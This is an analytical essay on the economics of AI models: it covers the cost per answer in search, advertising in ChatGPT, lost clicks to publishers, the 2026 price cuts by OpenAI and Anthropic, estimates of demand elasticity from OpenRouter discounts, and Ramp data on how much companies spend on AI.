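Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, also estimated 0.36 cents per reply, using a different method. They estimated that ChatGPT's servers cost $694,444 a day and divided this among 13 million daily users receiving 15 replies each. The two estimates match partly by coincidence, because Patel and Ahmad assumed replies of 2,000 tokens, about 30 times as long as Morgan Stanley assumed.

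Patel and Ahmad also estimated that Google earned 1.61 cents per search and spent 1.06 cents on everything from crawling the web to paying Apple to make Google its default search engine, leaving 0.55 cents. Adding a ChatGPT reply to every search would have used up about two-thirds of that, or $36 billion a year. They treated this as a thought experiment, since Google would have needed 4.1 million GPUs. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, estimated that a leaner version running on Google's own chips would cost $3 billion.

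The revenue figure is rough because it is based on an assumed 10 trillion searches a year, three times Morgan Stanley's count. On Morgan Stanley's count, revenue was 4.9 cents per search.

Microsoft had much less to lose than Google because its spending on AI answers would have brought in new revenue, while Google would have paid extra to answer searches it already had. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. By Patel and Ahmad's figures, AI replies to 1% of Google's searches would have cost about $360 million.

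### Break-even at 2023 and 2026 prices

Suppose an AI answer in search uses 1,500 input tokens, for the question and some extracts from web pages, and 500 output tokens. The table compares the cost of this answer with the 0.55 cents that Google had left from each search in 2022 after costs. The ChatGPT row is Patel and Ahmad's estimate of computing cost, and the other rows use OpenAI's list prices.

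| Model | Cost of one answer | Profit or loss per search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 7.5 cents | −6.95 cents |
| ChatGPT, February 2023 | 0.36 cents | +0.19 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | 4.0 cents | −3.45 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna, November 2026 | 0.04 cents | +0.51 cents |

Luna costs about 1/190 as much as GPT-4 did, and its predecessor easily beat GPT-4 on the GPQA science exam. Google could provide an answer of that quality for every search and keep more than 90% of its profit, but it couldn't afford to do this with the best model on sale.

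If AI leads people to search more, most of the 1.06 cents doesn't apply to the additional searches, because the staff and the Apple deal cost about the same either way. Revenue from those searches only has to cover the cost of their tokens. Tunguz puts Google's search ad revenue at $38.40 per thousand views, or 3.84 cents each, in *The GPU Revenue Ladder*. At Luna's price, one ad in every 96 answers would pay for the tokens. It would have taken one ad in every 11 answers at ChatGPT's estimated cost in early 2023, and two ads with every answer at GPT-4's price.

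Longer answers use up much of this saving. Reading ten average web pages and writing 1,000 tokens costs 0.30 cents at Luna's prices, nearly as much as a ChatGPT reply cost in 2023. People also type more when they expect a conversation. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that questions put to AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, are about three times as long as ordinary searches, though the question is a small part of the input.

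### Google's costs and revenue

Google publishes percentage changes in its costs but not the costs themselves. In October 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai (2024) said that the cost per query of AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, had fallen by more than 90% in 18 months while the model behind them doubled in size. Google cut the cost of serving its Gemini models by 78% during 2025, according to the *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026). On the *Q1 2026 earnings call* in April, Pichai (2026) reported a further fall of more than 30% in the cost of core AI responses since the move to Gemini 3. In July he said that AI Mode responses cost less than at any time since launch.

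These figures cover different products and periods, so they can't simply be multiplied together. The first two work out at about 4.5-fold a year, much slower than Epoch AI's 13-fold a year for a fixed exam score, partly because Google spent some of the saving on bigger and better models.

As costs fell, Google gave AI answers to far more people. It made AI Overviews a standard part of American search results in May 2024, and that October it expected them to reach more than a billion people a month. AI Mode had 75 million daily users in autumn 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. Pichai (2026) told investors in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users by July 2026.

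The collapse in profits that some feared in 2023 hasn't happened. Google's search business took in $162 billion in 2022 and $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 12% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But growth was down from 17% in the previous quarter, and Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% after the results. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026) reports that Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, gave AI Mode's lower earnings per query as one reason for the slowdown, along with currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending. He also said that most AI Mode queries were additional ones.

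Google hasn't said how much less AI Mode earns. Suppose it earns half as much per query as ordinary search, 20 of every 100 ordinary searches move to it, and people also ask it 30 questions they wouldn't have searched for. Queries would rise by 30% but revenue by only 5%, from $1.61 to $1.69. Cheaper tokens would barely help, because each AI Mode query would earn 0.8 cents less than an ordinary search, while its tokens may cost only 0.04 cents.

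### Advertising and cheap plans at OpenAI

OpenAI had no search profits to pay for its free users. In February 2026 it began showing ads in ChatGPT to people on its free plan and its $8-a-month Go plan. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) describes them as sponsored links with small graphics at the bottom of the chat. OpenAI chooses the ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and how the user responded to earlier ads. It says that advertisers see only totals, such as the number of views.

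By the end of August, ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is at most about $1 per user per year, or 8 cents a month. The next table assumes that each free user sends 100 messages a month, at 2,000 tokens per message, in the same mix as the search answer.

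| Model | Cost per user per month | Cost of a billion users per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $7.50 | $90 billion |
| ChatGPT, February 2023 | $0.36 | $4.3 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | $4.00 | $48 billion |
| GPT-6 Luna, November 2026 | $0.04 | $0.5 billion |

At this level of use, the ads would earn twice the cost of running a model like Luna, but less than a quarter of the estimated computing cost of early 2023. Ad revenue would equal Luna's cost at about 200 messages a month, or seven a day. Someone who sent 15 a day, as Patel and Ahmad assumed, would cost more than the ads earned. The calculation excludes images, web searches and long conversations, which cost more. But OpenAI's own cost should be below its list price, and its ads weren't yet on sale everywhere.

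Whether ad revenue keeps rising depends on whether the ads work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported in October that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, up from 20,000 in late August according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. But companies trying out a new kind of ad may not come back, and MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that advertising agencies were complaining that they weren't seeing results days before the August announcement.

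Subscriptions bring in far more per person. If a Go subscriber's own use costs $1 a month, the remaining $7 pays for 175 free users at Luna's price, compared with 19 at ChatGPT's estimated cost in early 2023. A company can therefore keep a large free service going when only a small share of users pay.

### Functions that moved from paid to free

OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to paying subscribers on 31 October 2024, to free users with an account on 16 December and to people without an account on 5 February 2025 (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026, *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*). Search Engine Journal reports that Google similarly extended its Personal Intelligence feature to free users in the United States in March 2026. The feature tailors answers to the user.

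Falling costs made these moves affordable but don't fully explain them. OpenAI was competing with Google for people's searches, and DeepSeek's free app became top news between the second and third steps. Companies also give things away to build an audience they can later sell to advertisers. In spring 2026 Google's Gemini chatbot still had no ads, though Google planned to add them eventually, according to The Decoder.

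### Fewer visits to websites

Websites have traditionally let search engines such as Google copy and index their pages in exchange for visitors. AI answers use those pages but often leave readers with no reason to visit them.

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 American desktop users in January 2026 to use a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group saw Google as usual. For a third group, the extension sent every search to AI Mode, but so many participants dropped out that the results are only suggestive.

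AI overviews appeared on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked on an average of 0.61 ordinary results when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 when they saw it, a fall of 38%. Searches that ended without any click were 33% more common with the overview. The revised version of Agarwal and Sen's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* reports a 39.8% fall in clicks and finds that the remaining visits were neither longer nor more engaged. Clicks on ads didn't change, which helps explain how Google could add AI answers without losing income. People who never saw the overviews were just as satisfied with their searches.

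If a website earns 1 cent in advertising from each visit, the 0.23 clicks lost per overview would cost the websites that supplied the material 0.23 cents. That is nearly six times the 0.04 cents that a short answer costs in tokens at Luna's price.

The other studies observe people or websites without assigning anyone to a group at random:

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) | Results pages with and without an AI Overview, in a panel of users | Clicks on a result in 8% of visits with an overview and 15% without; clicks on the overview's sources in 1% |
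| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* | English Wikipedia articles and the same articles in German and French, before and after May 2024 | 5.45% fewer search visits relative to German, 4.82% relative to French |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), citing a trade survey | Publishers' visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 and a year earlier | Median fall of 10% |

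The panel study can't separate the effect of the overview from the effect of the kind of search that triggers one. Someone asking a simple factual question may be less likely to click on anything, even without an overview.

The Wikipedia comparison, by contrast, dilutes the effect, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States, where overviews arrived first, and Google showed them on only some searches. If American readers accounted for the whole fall, their visits dropped by 12 to 14%, assuming nothing else affected English-language traffic at the same time. Even the diluted effect is about 100 million fewer visits a month.

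Chatbots send people to websites even less often. Shi and colleagues tracked American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. People visited another website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Twenty to thirty weeks after a household started using ChatGPT, its searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo had fallen by about 39%. At these rates, a household that replaces 39 of every 100 searches with ChatGPT sessions would make about 21 visits to other websites instead of 31.

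But households choose when to start using ChatGPT, perhaps because their work or interests are changing. Shi and colleagues therefore also studied what happened when OpenAI opened web search to people without accounts, a change whose timing users didn't choose. Households that gained access used ChatGPT more, but their ordinary searches didn't clearly change overall, though they fell by 36% among households that had searched less to begin with.

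### Google's reply and the opt-out

Google argues that AI answers make people search more and that websites therefore gain visits overall. In October 2025 Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) put total clicks at "billions of clicks to sites every day". In July 2026 Pichai said that AI features alone were sending websites billions of clicks a week.

Neither number measures how many clicks publishers would have received without the AI answers. Agarwal and Sen found that people with overviews searched no more than people without them. Two weeks may be too short for habits to change, though, and Pichai has said that the growth in searching builds up as people learn what Google can answer. Google could settle much of this by publishing clicks per search over time, including for searches that show an overview.

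Competition authorities in Britain and the European Union are examining AI Overviews. Google has promised controls that let publishers keep their content out of its AI answers, starting with a test in the UK. Stronach reports in *Study* that Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer who co-founded the campaign group Movement for an Open Web, told the Guardian that the controls were only a first step because they gave publishers no way to be paid. A publisher that opts out alone may not recover many visits, since Google can write much the same answer from competing publishers' pages.

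## The price cuts of summer 2026

Sellers of closed models rarely change a price after launch. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the prices of models it had just released, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released new models that cost much less than their old ones. OpenAI also discounted two of its three newest models on OpenRouter for 19 days and left the third at full price, which allows a comparison of how customers used each.

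### From June to September

OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 family on 26 June 2026, with Sol as the largest model, Terra in the middle and Luna as the smallest. The table shows prices per million tokens at each later step. Most of the prices come from *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), and Terra's come from the forum thread VeitB started. The last column shows the cost of the same coding job used above for DeepSeek, a million tokens of mostly cached input.

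| Date | Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Coding job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 | 195 cents |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 | $0.25 | $15.00 | 98 cents |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $0.10 | $6.00 | 39 cents |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | 70 cents |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 | 175 cents |
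| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra, after cut | $2.00 | $0.20 | $12.00 | 78 cents |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, after cut | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | 7.8 cents |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, after cut | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 | 140 cents |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $0.25 | $50.00 | 283 cents |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | 350 cents |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | 122 cents |
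| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | 70 cents |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | 3.5 cents |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | 61 cents |

OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July, three weeks after the model went on sale. Such cuts often take months, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI attributed the cut to cheaper serving and said Sol itself had rewritten some of the software that runs the models. Those savings were too small to explain an 80% cut, and competition probably explains much of the rest. Woolf notes that on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

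Anthropic had planned to raise the launch price of Claude Sonnet 5, but on 10 August it made that price permanent. Eleven days later, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol for three months. Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) described the cut as coming amid growing competition from Anthropic and Chinese models.

In September the two companies began to compete on the price of cached input too. Claude Fable 5.1 kept its predecessor's prices of $10 and $50 but charged 75% less for cached tokens. Woolf estimates that this made the model 70 to 75% cheaper for coding agents, on the grounds that cached input makes up 96 to 99% of their spending. That figure looks like cached input's share of tokens, because its share of spending was far smaller in the Kimi K3 coding runs. The coding job in the table became only 19% cheaper. GPT-6 Astra came out two days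 later at the same $10 and $50 but without the lower cache price, so the same job cost 24% more on it than on Fable 5.1. By the end of the month OpenAI had halved the cached rate on its next Sol model to 5% of the input price, matching Anthropic's rate for Opus 5.5.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna about an hour after Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, according to a blog post by Willison (2026). OpenAI must have prepared the release earlier, but it could have changed the prices within that hour. GPT-6 Sol cost the same as Claude Sonnet 5 and half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol did after its August price cut.

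In three months, the cost of the coding job fell from $1.95 to 61 cents on OpenAI's Sol models, and from 39 cents to 3.5 cents on Luna. A newer model may also need fewer tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, the model costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5. Lower prices alone cut the cost of the coding job by 30%, so the rest of the saving would require about 14% fewer tokens per task. List prices for the most expensive models stayed the same until November, when Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40.

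### What customers did at 60% and 90% off

From 27 July to 14 August, OpenAI sold Terra and Luna at half price through OpenRouter. On 30 July it also cut their list prices, and the discount applied on top of the cuts. Luna then cost 90% less on OpenRouter than it had earlier in the month, and Terra cost 60% less. Sol, released on the same day as the other two, stayed at full price until 17 August.

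OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use in those 19 days with the average for 8 to 26 July. Luna's token use rose to 13.8 times its earlier level after its price fell to a tenth. If the mix of input, cached and output tokens stayed the same, spending on Luna rose to 13.8 × 0.1, or 1.38 times its earlier level. The elasticity is 1.14, because 10 to the power of 1.14 is about 13.8.

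| Model | Price from 30 July, as a share of the old price | Daily tokens | Spending | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10% | 13.8-fold | +38% | 1.14 |
| Terra | 40% | 5.6-fold | +124% | 1.88 |
| Sol | 100% | 1.1-fold | +11% | none, as its price didn't change |

This treats the full discount as if it had applied from the start, but the 13.8-fold and 5.6-fold averages include 27 to 29 July, when both models were only 50% off and customers presumably bought less. If the elasticity was the same throughout, it was about 1.20 for Luna and 1.94 for Terra, and spending rose by about 53% and 130%.

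Terra's much higher figure is odd. One possible reason is that the 60% cut brought Terra's price to $1 for input and $6 for output, the same as Luna's a few weeks earlier, so anyone willing to pay Luna's old price could now get a better model. Terra's use was also tiny beforehand. The two models together made up 0.7% of OpenRouter's tokens, so even a small increase in tokens would be a large multiple.

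Sol is a useful comparison because it had the same maker and launch date. If all three models would have grown by Sol's 11% anyway, Luna's elasticity drops slightly, to 1.09 before the correction for the first three days. But Sol's growth may differ from what a small, cheap model would have had in its second month on sale. Some developers test a new model for weeks before they send it much work.

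### Why the whole market responds less

OpenRouter presented these results as an example of the Jevons paradox. But the paradox requires total compute use to rise, and a discount on two models can multiply their use without raising the total.

Suppose a company sells 10 million tokens a day from one model, then halves the price. Sales rise to 30 million, with 15 million of the increase coming from customers of rival models and 5 million from new use. The elasticity for that model is about 1.6. If every seller had halved its price on the same day, customers would have had no reason to switch, and the model's sales would have risen by only the 5 million tokens of new use, for an elasticity of about 0.6. Predicting total use requires the lower figure.

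Terra and Luna's share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8% during the discount. Other companies' models lost 5.3 percentage points, about three quarters of the gain, and OpenAI's other models lost most of the rest. Because a gain in share for one model always means a loss for others, these figures don't show how many of the tokens were new.

OpenRouter's total traffic gives a rough check on how much of the increase was new use. OpenAI's tokens nearly doubled while its share went from 7.1% to 12.4%, a 1.75-fold rise, so total tokens can have grown by no more than about 15%. Weekly tokens had already risen from 3.23 trillion to 9.89 trillion in the six months to February 2026, according to *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a New York University thesis (Lisk, 2026). At that pace, they would grow by about 12% in 19 days without any discount. The additional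 Terra and Luna tokens equaled about 8% of all OpenRouter traffic before the discount, so if they had all been new use, the total should have grown by about 20%. Growth may have slowed by the summer, which would leave more room for new use, but most of the extra tokens probably replaced others.

Some of OpenRouter's growth may also have been requests that companies previously sent elsewhere. OpenAI's list-price cuts applied everywhere, but the additional 50% discount was available through OpenRouter. A company that normally bought directly from OpenAI could halve its bill by sending the same requests through OpenRouter, which would count them as growth.

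Of the more than 100,000 customers who tried the discounted models, about 32% used Terra or Luna at all in the six days after the discount ended, and 18% used them at least as heavily as before. Some of the others may be occasional users who hadn't left, since six days is a short period. Yet the two models' daily token use was 1.38 times as high as during the discount, which OpenRouter said on X was "mostly thanks to a few whales", meaning very large accounts. A few such accounts can make up for the loss of many small ones. If 99 customers each buy a million tokens a day and one buys 100 million, total use still rises by 17% when 67 of the small customers leave and the large one doubles its purchases.

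Ending the discount doubled the price of both models, since OpenAI's own July cuts stayed in force. Customers then bought 38% more. This is more likely because a few companies finished testing the models and moved large jobs onto them, which they would have done at either price, than because demand rises with price. It is therefore also unclear how much of the rise during the discount came from the low price.

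### The Sol discount and market-share figures

On 17 August OpenAI halved Sol's price on OpenRouter, and at about the same time on a similar service run by the software company Vercel. The offer ran until 18 September. OpenAI's own price stayed the same at first, as did Microsoft's and Amazon's. SemiAnalysis suggested a motive, according to 杨's article *GPT-5.6 Sol独家限时半价* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The two services carry a tiny part of OpenAI's traffic, but they are the main public sources for estimating AI companies' market shares. If Sol's use there doubled within a month, investors might conclude that OpenAI was winning a major victory over Anthropic.

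Neither OpenAI nor the two services gave a reason for the discount. A more ordinary explanation is that developers use these services to try out models, so a discount there reaches people who are choosing what to build on, and it costs little because the volumes are small. Whatever the motive, Sol's use on OpenRouter jumped as soon as its price fell, as Terra's and Luna's had, and OpenAI's share of tokens there had already risen by three quarters during the earlier discount. OpenRouter's rankings that August therefore partly reflected who was offering a discount, which made them a less reliable guide to which company was ahead.

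### Other estimates of elasticity

Other studies have estimated how token use varies with price. Demirer and colleagues compare different hosts of the same open-weight model, and Lisk compares groups of models. OpenRouter's 2025 study of its traffic compares all the models on the site. Anthropic's 2025 Economic Index compares the kinds of tasks that developers send to Claude through their own software.

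| Source | What it compares | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Luna discount | One model before and during a discount | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Terra discount | One model before and during a discount | 1.9 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open-weight model, day by day | 1.11 |
| Lisk | One company's models in one price tier, week by week | 0.78 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Kinds of task, all done by Claude | about 0.3 |
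| OpenRouter, 2025 | Cheap models and expensive ones | 0.05 to 0.07 |

OpenRouter's 2025 figure is so low mainly because expensive models tend to be better. People use them heavily despite the price, so a comparison across models makes it look as though price hardly matters. In their own data, Demirer and colleagues get an elasticity of 0.55 when they compare all open-weight models on the same day, and 1.08 when they compare only hosts of the same model, which keeps quality the same. Their preferred figure of 1.11 also removes permanent differences between hosts, such as reputation, and uses only day-to-day changes.

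The margin of error on that 1.11 is about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true elasticity could be above or below one. Some of the response is also automatic, because OpenRouter's software picks the host unless the customer does, and price is one of the factors it uses. Demirer and colleagues reason that the elasticity for the whole market must be well below that for a single host, and conclude that cheaper tokens were unlikely to raise total spending in the short run.

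Lisk could not estimate demand for individual models because their prices almost never changed. Only about 0.02% of the price variation in the data came from a model's own price changing over time. Lisk therefore grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value tiers and tracked the average price of each group. That average changes more, but it can fall because customers shift to a cheaper model within the group, even if no list price changes.

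The estimate also depends on how many tokens people buy outside OpenRouter, which Lisk had to assume. The elasticity is 0.78 if the total market is twice the size of OpenRouter, and 1.10 if it is 1.5 times the size. If it is three times the size, the calculation breaks down and implies that higher prices attract customers. Activant Capital puts OpenRouter's share of global tokens at 5 to 10%, which would make the market 10 to 20 times its size, so the 0.78 is shaky.

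If the elasticity is below one, a company could raise its price, sell fewer tokens and still take in more money. A company that cared only about this year's profit would do that. Lisk suggests that AI companies may be holding prices down to win customers who will later find it hard to leave, which would fit the events of the following summer.

Anthropic's 0.3 is the only figure in the table that excludes switching between sellers, because every task in it went to Claude. After allowing for differences between tasks, developers sent slightly fewer requests for those that need more tokens and so cost more. But the figure compares different kinds of work instead of following the same work as its price falls, and it doesn't include products that nobody has built yet.

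These estimates all measure fairly quick responses or differences at one moment, so none captures what companies do over a few years of falling prices. Demirer and colleagues leave open the possibility that the long-run response is larger, and some of their evidence points that way. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, in February 2025, total token use on OpenRouter rose roughly in line with the new model's use, and other popular models lost little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a more expensive model released the same month, drew its users almost entirely from the previous version.

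More recent data from Vercel, which Woolf cites, show that the average cost per token fell to 43% of its April 2026 level by the autumn while total spending rose. Customers must therefore have bought at least 2.3 times as many tokens. Woolf attributes the rise in spending to better models, but neither Vercel's figures nor OpenRouter's are enough to separate the effect of better models from that of lower prices.

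### Why closed models keep customers at higher prices

Open-weight models supplied only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, though they were far cheaper than comparable closed models. Their share had been 45% that August and fell after xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap closed model for programmers. This suggests many developers had used open-weight models for their low price and switched when a closed model came close enough in price.

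Lisk finds that customers mostly switch between models of the same kind, open or closed. When one group of models got 1% more expensive, demand for another group of the same kind rose by 0.126% on average, while demand for a group of the other kind rose by 0.008%. The summer discount partly fits this pattern. Anthropic's token volume fell while that of most large rivals grew, even though Anthropic had released Opus 5 three days before the discount began.

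Closed models may have lost their majority of tokens on OpenRouter by the middle of 2026. PixelMind AI's *Chinese Models Now Run 60% of OpenRouter Traffic* cites a CNBC report that Chinese open-weight models carried more than 60% of traffic in May. Digital Applied (2026) put the share of Chinese models at just over 45% in early June. The share is unlikely to have fallen that far within weeks, so the two figures probably measure different things. Even with 60% of tokens, models that cost a tenth as much per token as the rest would account for only about 13% of spending.

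Customers keep spending on closed models partly because comparing prices per token overstates what they would save by switching to open-weight models. In CNBC's test, the same evaluations cost $4,811 on Claude, $1,071 on DeepSeek and $948 on Kimi, a saving of about 80%. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that for agents, the number of steps and the failure rate matter far more than the price of a token. For example, a closed model might cost 50 cents a task and fail 5% of the time, while an open-weight model might cost 10 cents and fail 10% of the time.

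| Total cost per task | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A failure costs $10 to fix | $1.00 | $1.10 |
| A failure costs $1 to fix | $0.55 | $0.20 |
| A failure costs $10 to fix, and all tokens get ten times cheaper | $0.55 | $1.01 |

When mistakes are expensive, the closed model is the better buy even at five times the price, and a general fall in token prices increases its advantage. The open-weight model's saving on tokens shrinks from 40 cents to 4, while its additional failures still cost 50 cents. The open-weight model is clearly the better buy when mistakes cost little.

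Prices paid on OpenRouter partly support this. In late 2025, programmers used the most capable models of any group, and customers doing translation used the least capable and paid 17 cents per million input tokens. But customers doing legal work paid only 16 cents, even though legal mistakes can be very expensive. Perhaps much of that work was sorting documents, or the customers were start-ups still testing their products.

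Habit also affects which model a company uses. Among companies buying models through Microsoft's cloud in mid-2025, about half used a single model in a given month, and most of the rest sent more than 90% of their work to one model. Prompts and tools tuned for one model often need reworking for another, and saving a few hundred dollars a month may not justify an engineer's time.

OpenRouter's traffic is also not typical of the wider market, and could understate open-weight models' share of it. Activant Capital notes that large companies mostly buy through the big cloud providers, and that OpenRouter doesn't host customers' own adapted versions of open-weight models. Fireworks, which does host them, says it processes about nine times as many tokens a day as OpenRouter.

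This price gap has narrowed among the cheapest models. In early August, the coding job cost 2.2 cents on DeepSeek's V4 Flash and 7.8 cents on GPT-5.6 Luna, even after Luna's 80% price cut. DeepSeek then raised its prices, and OpenAI cut its own again. By late September, the job cost 3.5 cents on GPT-6 Luna and 3.6 cents on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at off-peak rates. Choosing the open-weight V4.1 Flash no longer saved developers money unless another host sold it for less.

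## Company spending on AI in 2026

OpenAI's summer discounts on OpenRouter lasted a few weeks and mainly reached developers. Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, has records of what its customers pay AI companies, so it can follow a broader group of buyers through the whole year. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* describes a sample of more than 70,000 US businesses. The sample had grown to more than 85,000 by early November, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026).

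The table shows AI spending per employee per month when Ramp first published it, earlier in 2026, and in October. The October figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026).

| Firms, ranked by AI spending per employee | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $7,450 | $10,200 | 37% |
| Top 10% | $611 | $801 | 31% |
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 | 43% |

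The median firm spends less on AI per employee than a typical chatbot subscription costs, so a cut in token prices hardly affects its bill. The top 1% of firms account for about 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses, and most of these firms are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. Ramp's totals therefore depend on several hundred similar firms.

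### Budgets gone by April

Early in 2026 some large technology companies encouraged staff to use as much AI as they could, a practice that employees and journalists called "tokenmaxxing". Amazon and Meta kept leaderboards of token use. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said an engineer paid $500,000 should use $250,000 of tokens a year. Ramp found no group of firms near that level, with even the top 1% spending less than half a typical engineer's salary on AI per employee.

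Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months as its staff took up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026). The company then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month.

Rogelberg also quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who called the rise in spending the Jevons paradox in action. Analysts at the consultancy Bain found that token prices halved during 2025 while consumption grew by 450%. On those figures, spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level.

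But the article misreads its main evidence for 2026. It cites the Token Expenditure Index, from the data company Silicon Data, as showing that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) explains that, despite its name, the index tracks the average price paid per million tokens. The doubling meant buyers were paying twice as much per token, presumably because they had moved to more expensive models. The index peaked at $2.07 in late May. Ramp's own average, which covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, peaked at $1.15 in March.

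Companies moved to better models so quickly that the effective price they paid per token rose, yet they also used more tokens. Their higher usage was therefore not simply a response to cheaper tokens.

### Caps and cheaper default models

Amazon and Meta dropped their leaderboards in May, and Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, according to *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). Other companies made mid-priced models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet the default for their staff.

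Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (September 2026) reports that the effective price of tokens had fallen 41% from its March peak, to 68 cents per million. The most capable models (Opus, Fable and Sol) accounted for 45% of tokens, down from 53% in early August. Both changes reduced what AI companies earned per token, and the rise in volume no longer clearly made up for it.

The move to cheaper models explains little of the fall in price. In April 2026 Ramp's customers paid an average of $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and 62 cents for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At those rates, a drop in the best models' share of tokens from 53% to 45% would lower the average price by only about 4%. Between the start of August and early September, OpenAI's effective price fell 38% and Anthropic's 22%, so price cuts and caching must have mattered more. Chris Clark, a co-founder of OpenRouter, told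 Phillips that longer agent sessions were lowering average prices because so much of their input is cached.

Open-weight models probably explain little of the fall among Ramp's customers. Ramp estimates open-weight use from the share of customers who paid for a service that offers several companies' models. Only 3.6% did, and those services sell closed models too. Steve Hou of Silicon Data named open-weight models as a cause, but Silicon Data's price index includes them and Ramp's doesn't.

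The heaviest spenders appeared to cut back first. Ramp reported that monthly spending per employee in the top 1% fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. It warned that many engineers take August off and that estimates for such a small group fluctuate a lot. Ramp first estimated July spending at about $7,400, then raised the figure as more transactions came in. If it raises the August figure by the same proportion, the fall would shrink to less than 3%.

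The revisions were probably large. October's figure was 9% higher than September's, so September's was about $9,400, or 30% above the first estimate for August. These firms account for so much of Ramp's total that their spending can't have jumped 30% in a month when the total was flat. A revision or a change in the sample must explain most of the gap. SaaStr still put the group's peak in July, but how much the group cut spending in August is very uncertain.

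The slowdown in total spending is better established. In late October Kharazian told Phillips that for two months token use had risen while spending held flat, which Ramp had not seen before. October's spending was a new peak, but only 1.65% above September's. The average token price had fallen 21% in a month, so customers must have bought roughly 29% more tokens.

### Flat spending on OpenRouter

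EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) summarises OpenRouter's own analysis, published in November. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, paid tokens rose 44-fold, spending rose 7.6-fold and the average price fell 83%. In the last four weeks, customers bought 39% more tokens than in the previous four and spent the same amount. The analysis leaves out subscriptions, direct purchases from AI companies and customers who use OpenRouter with their own accounts elsewhere.

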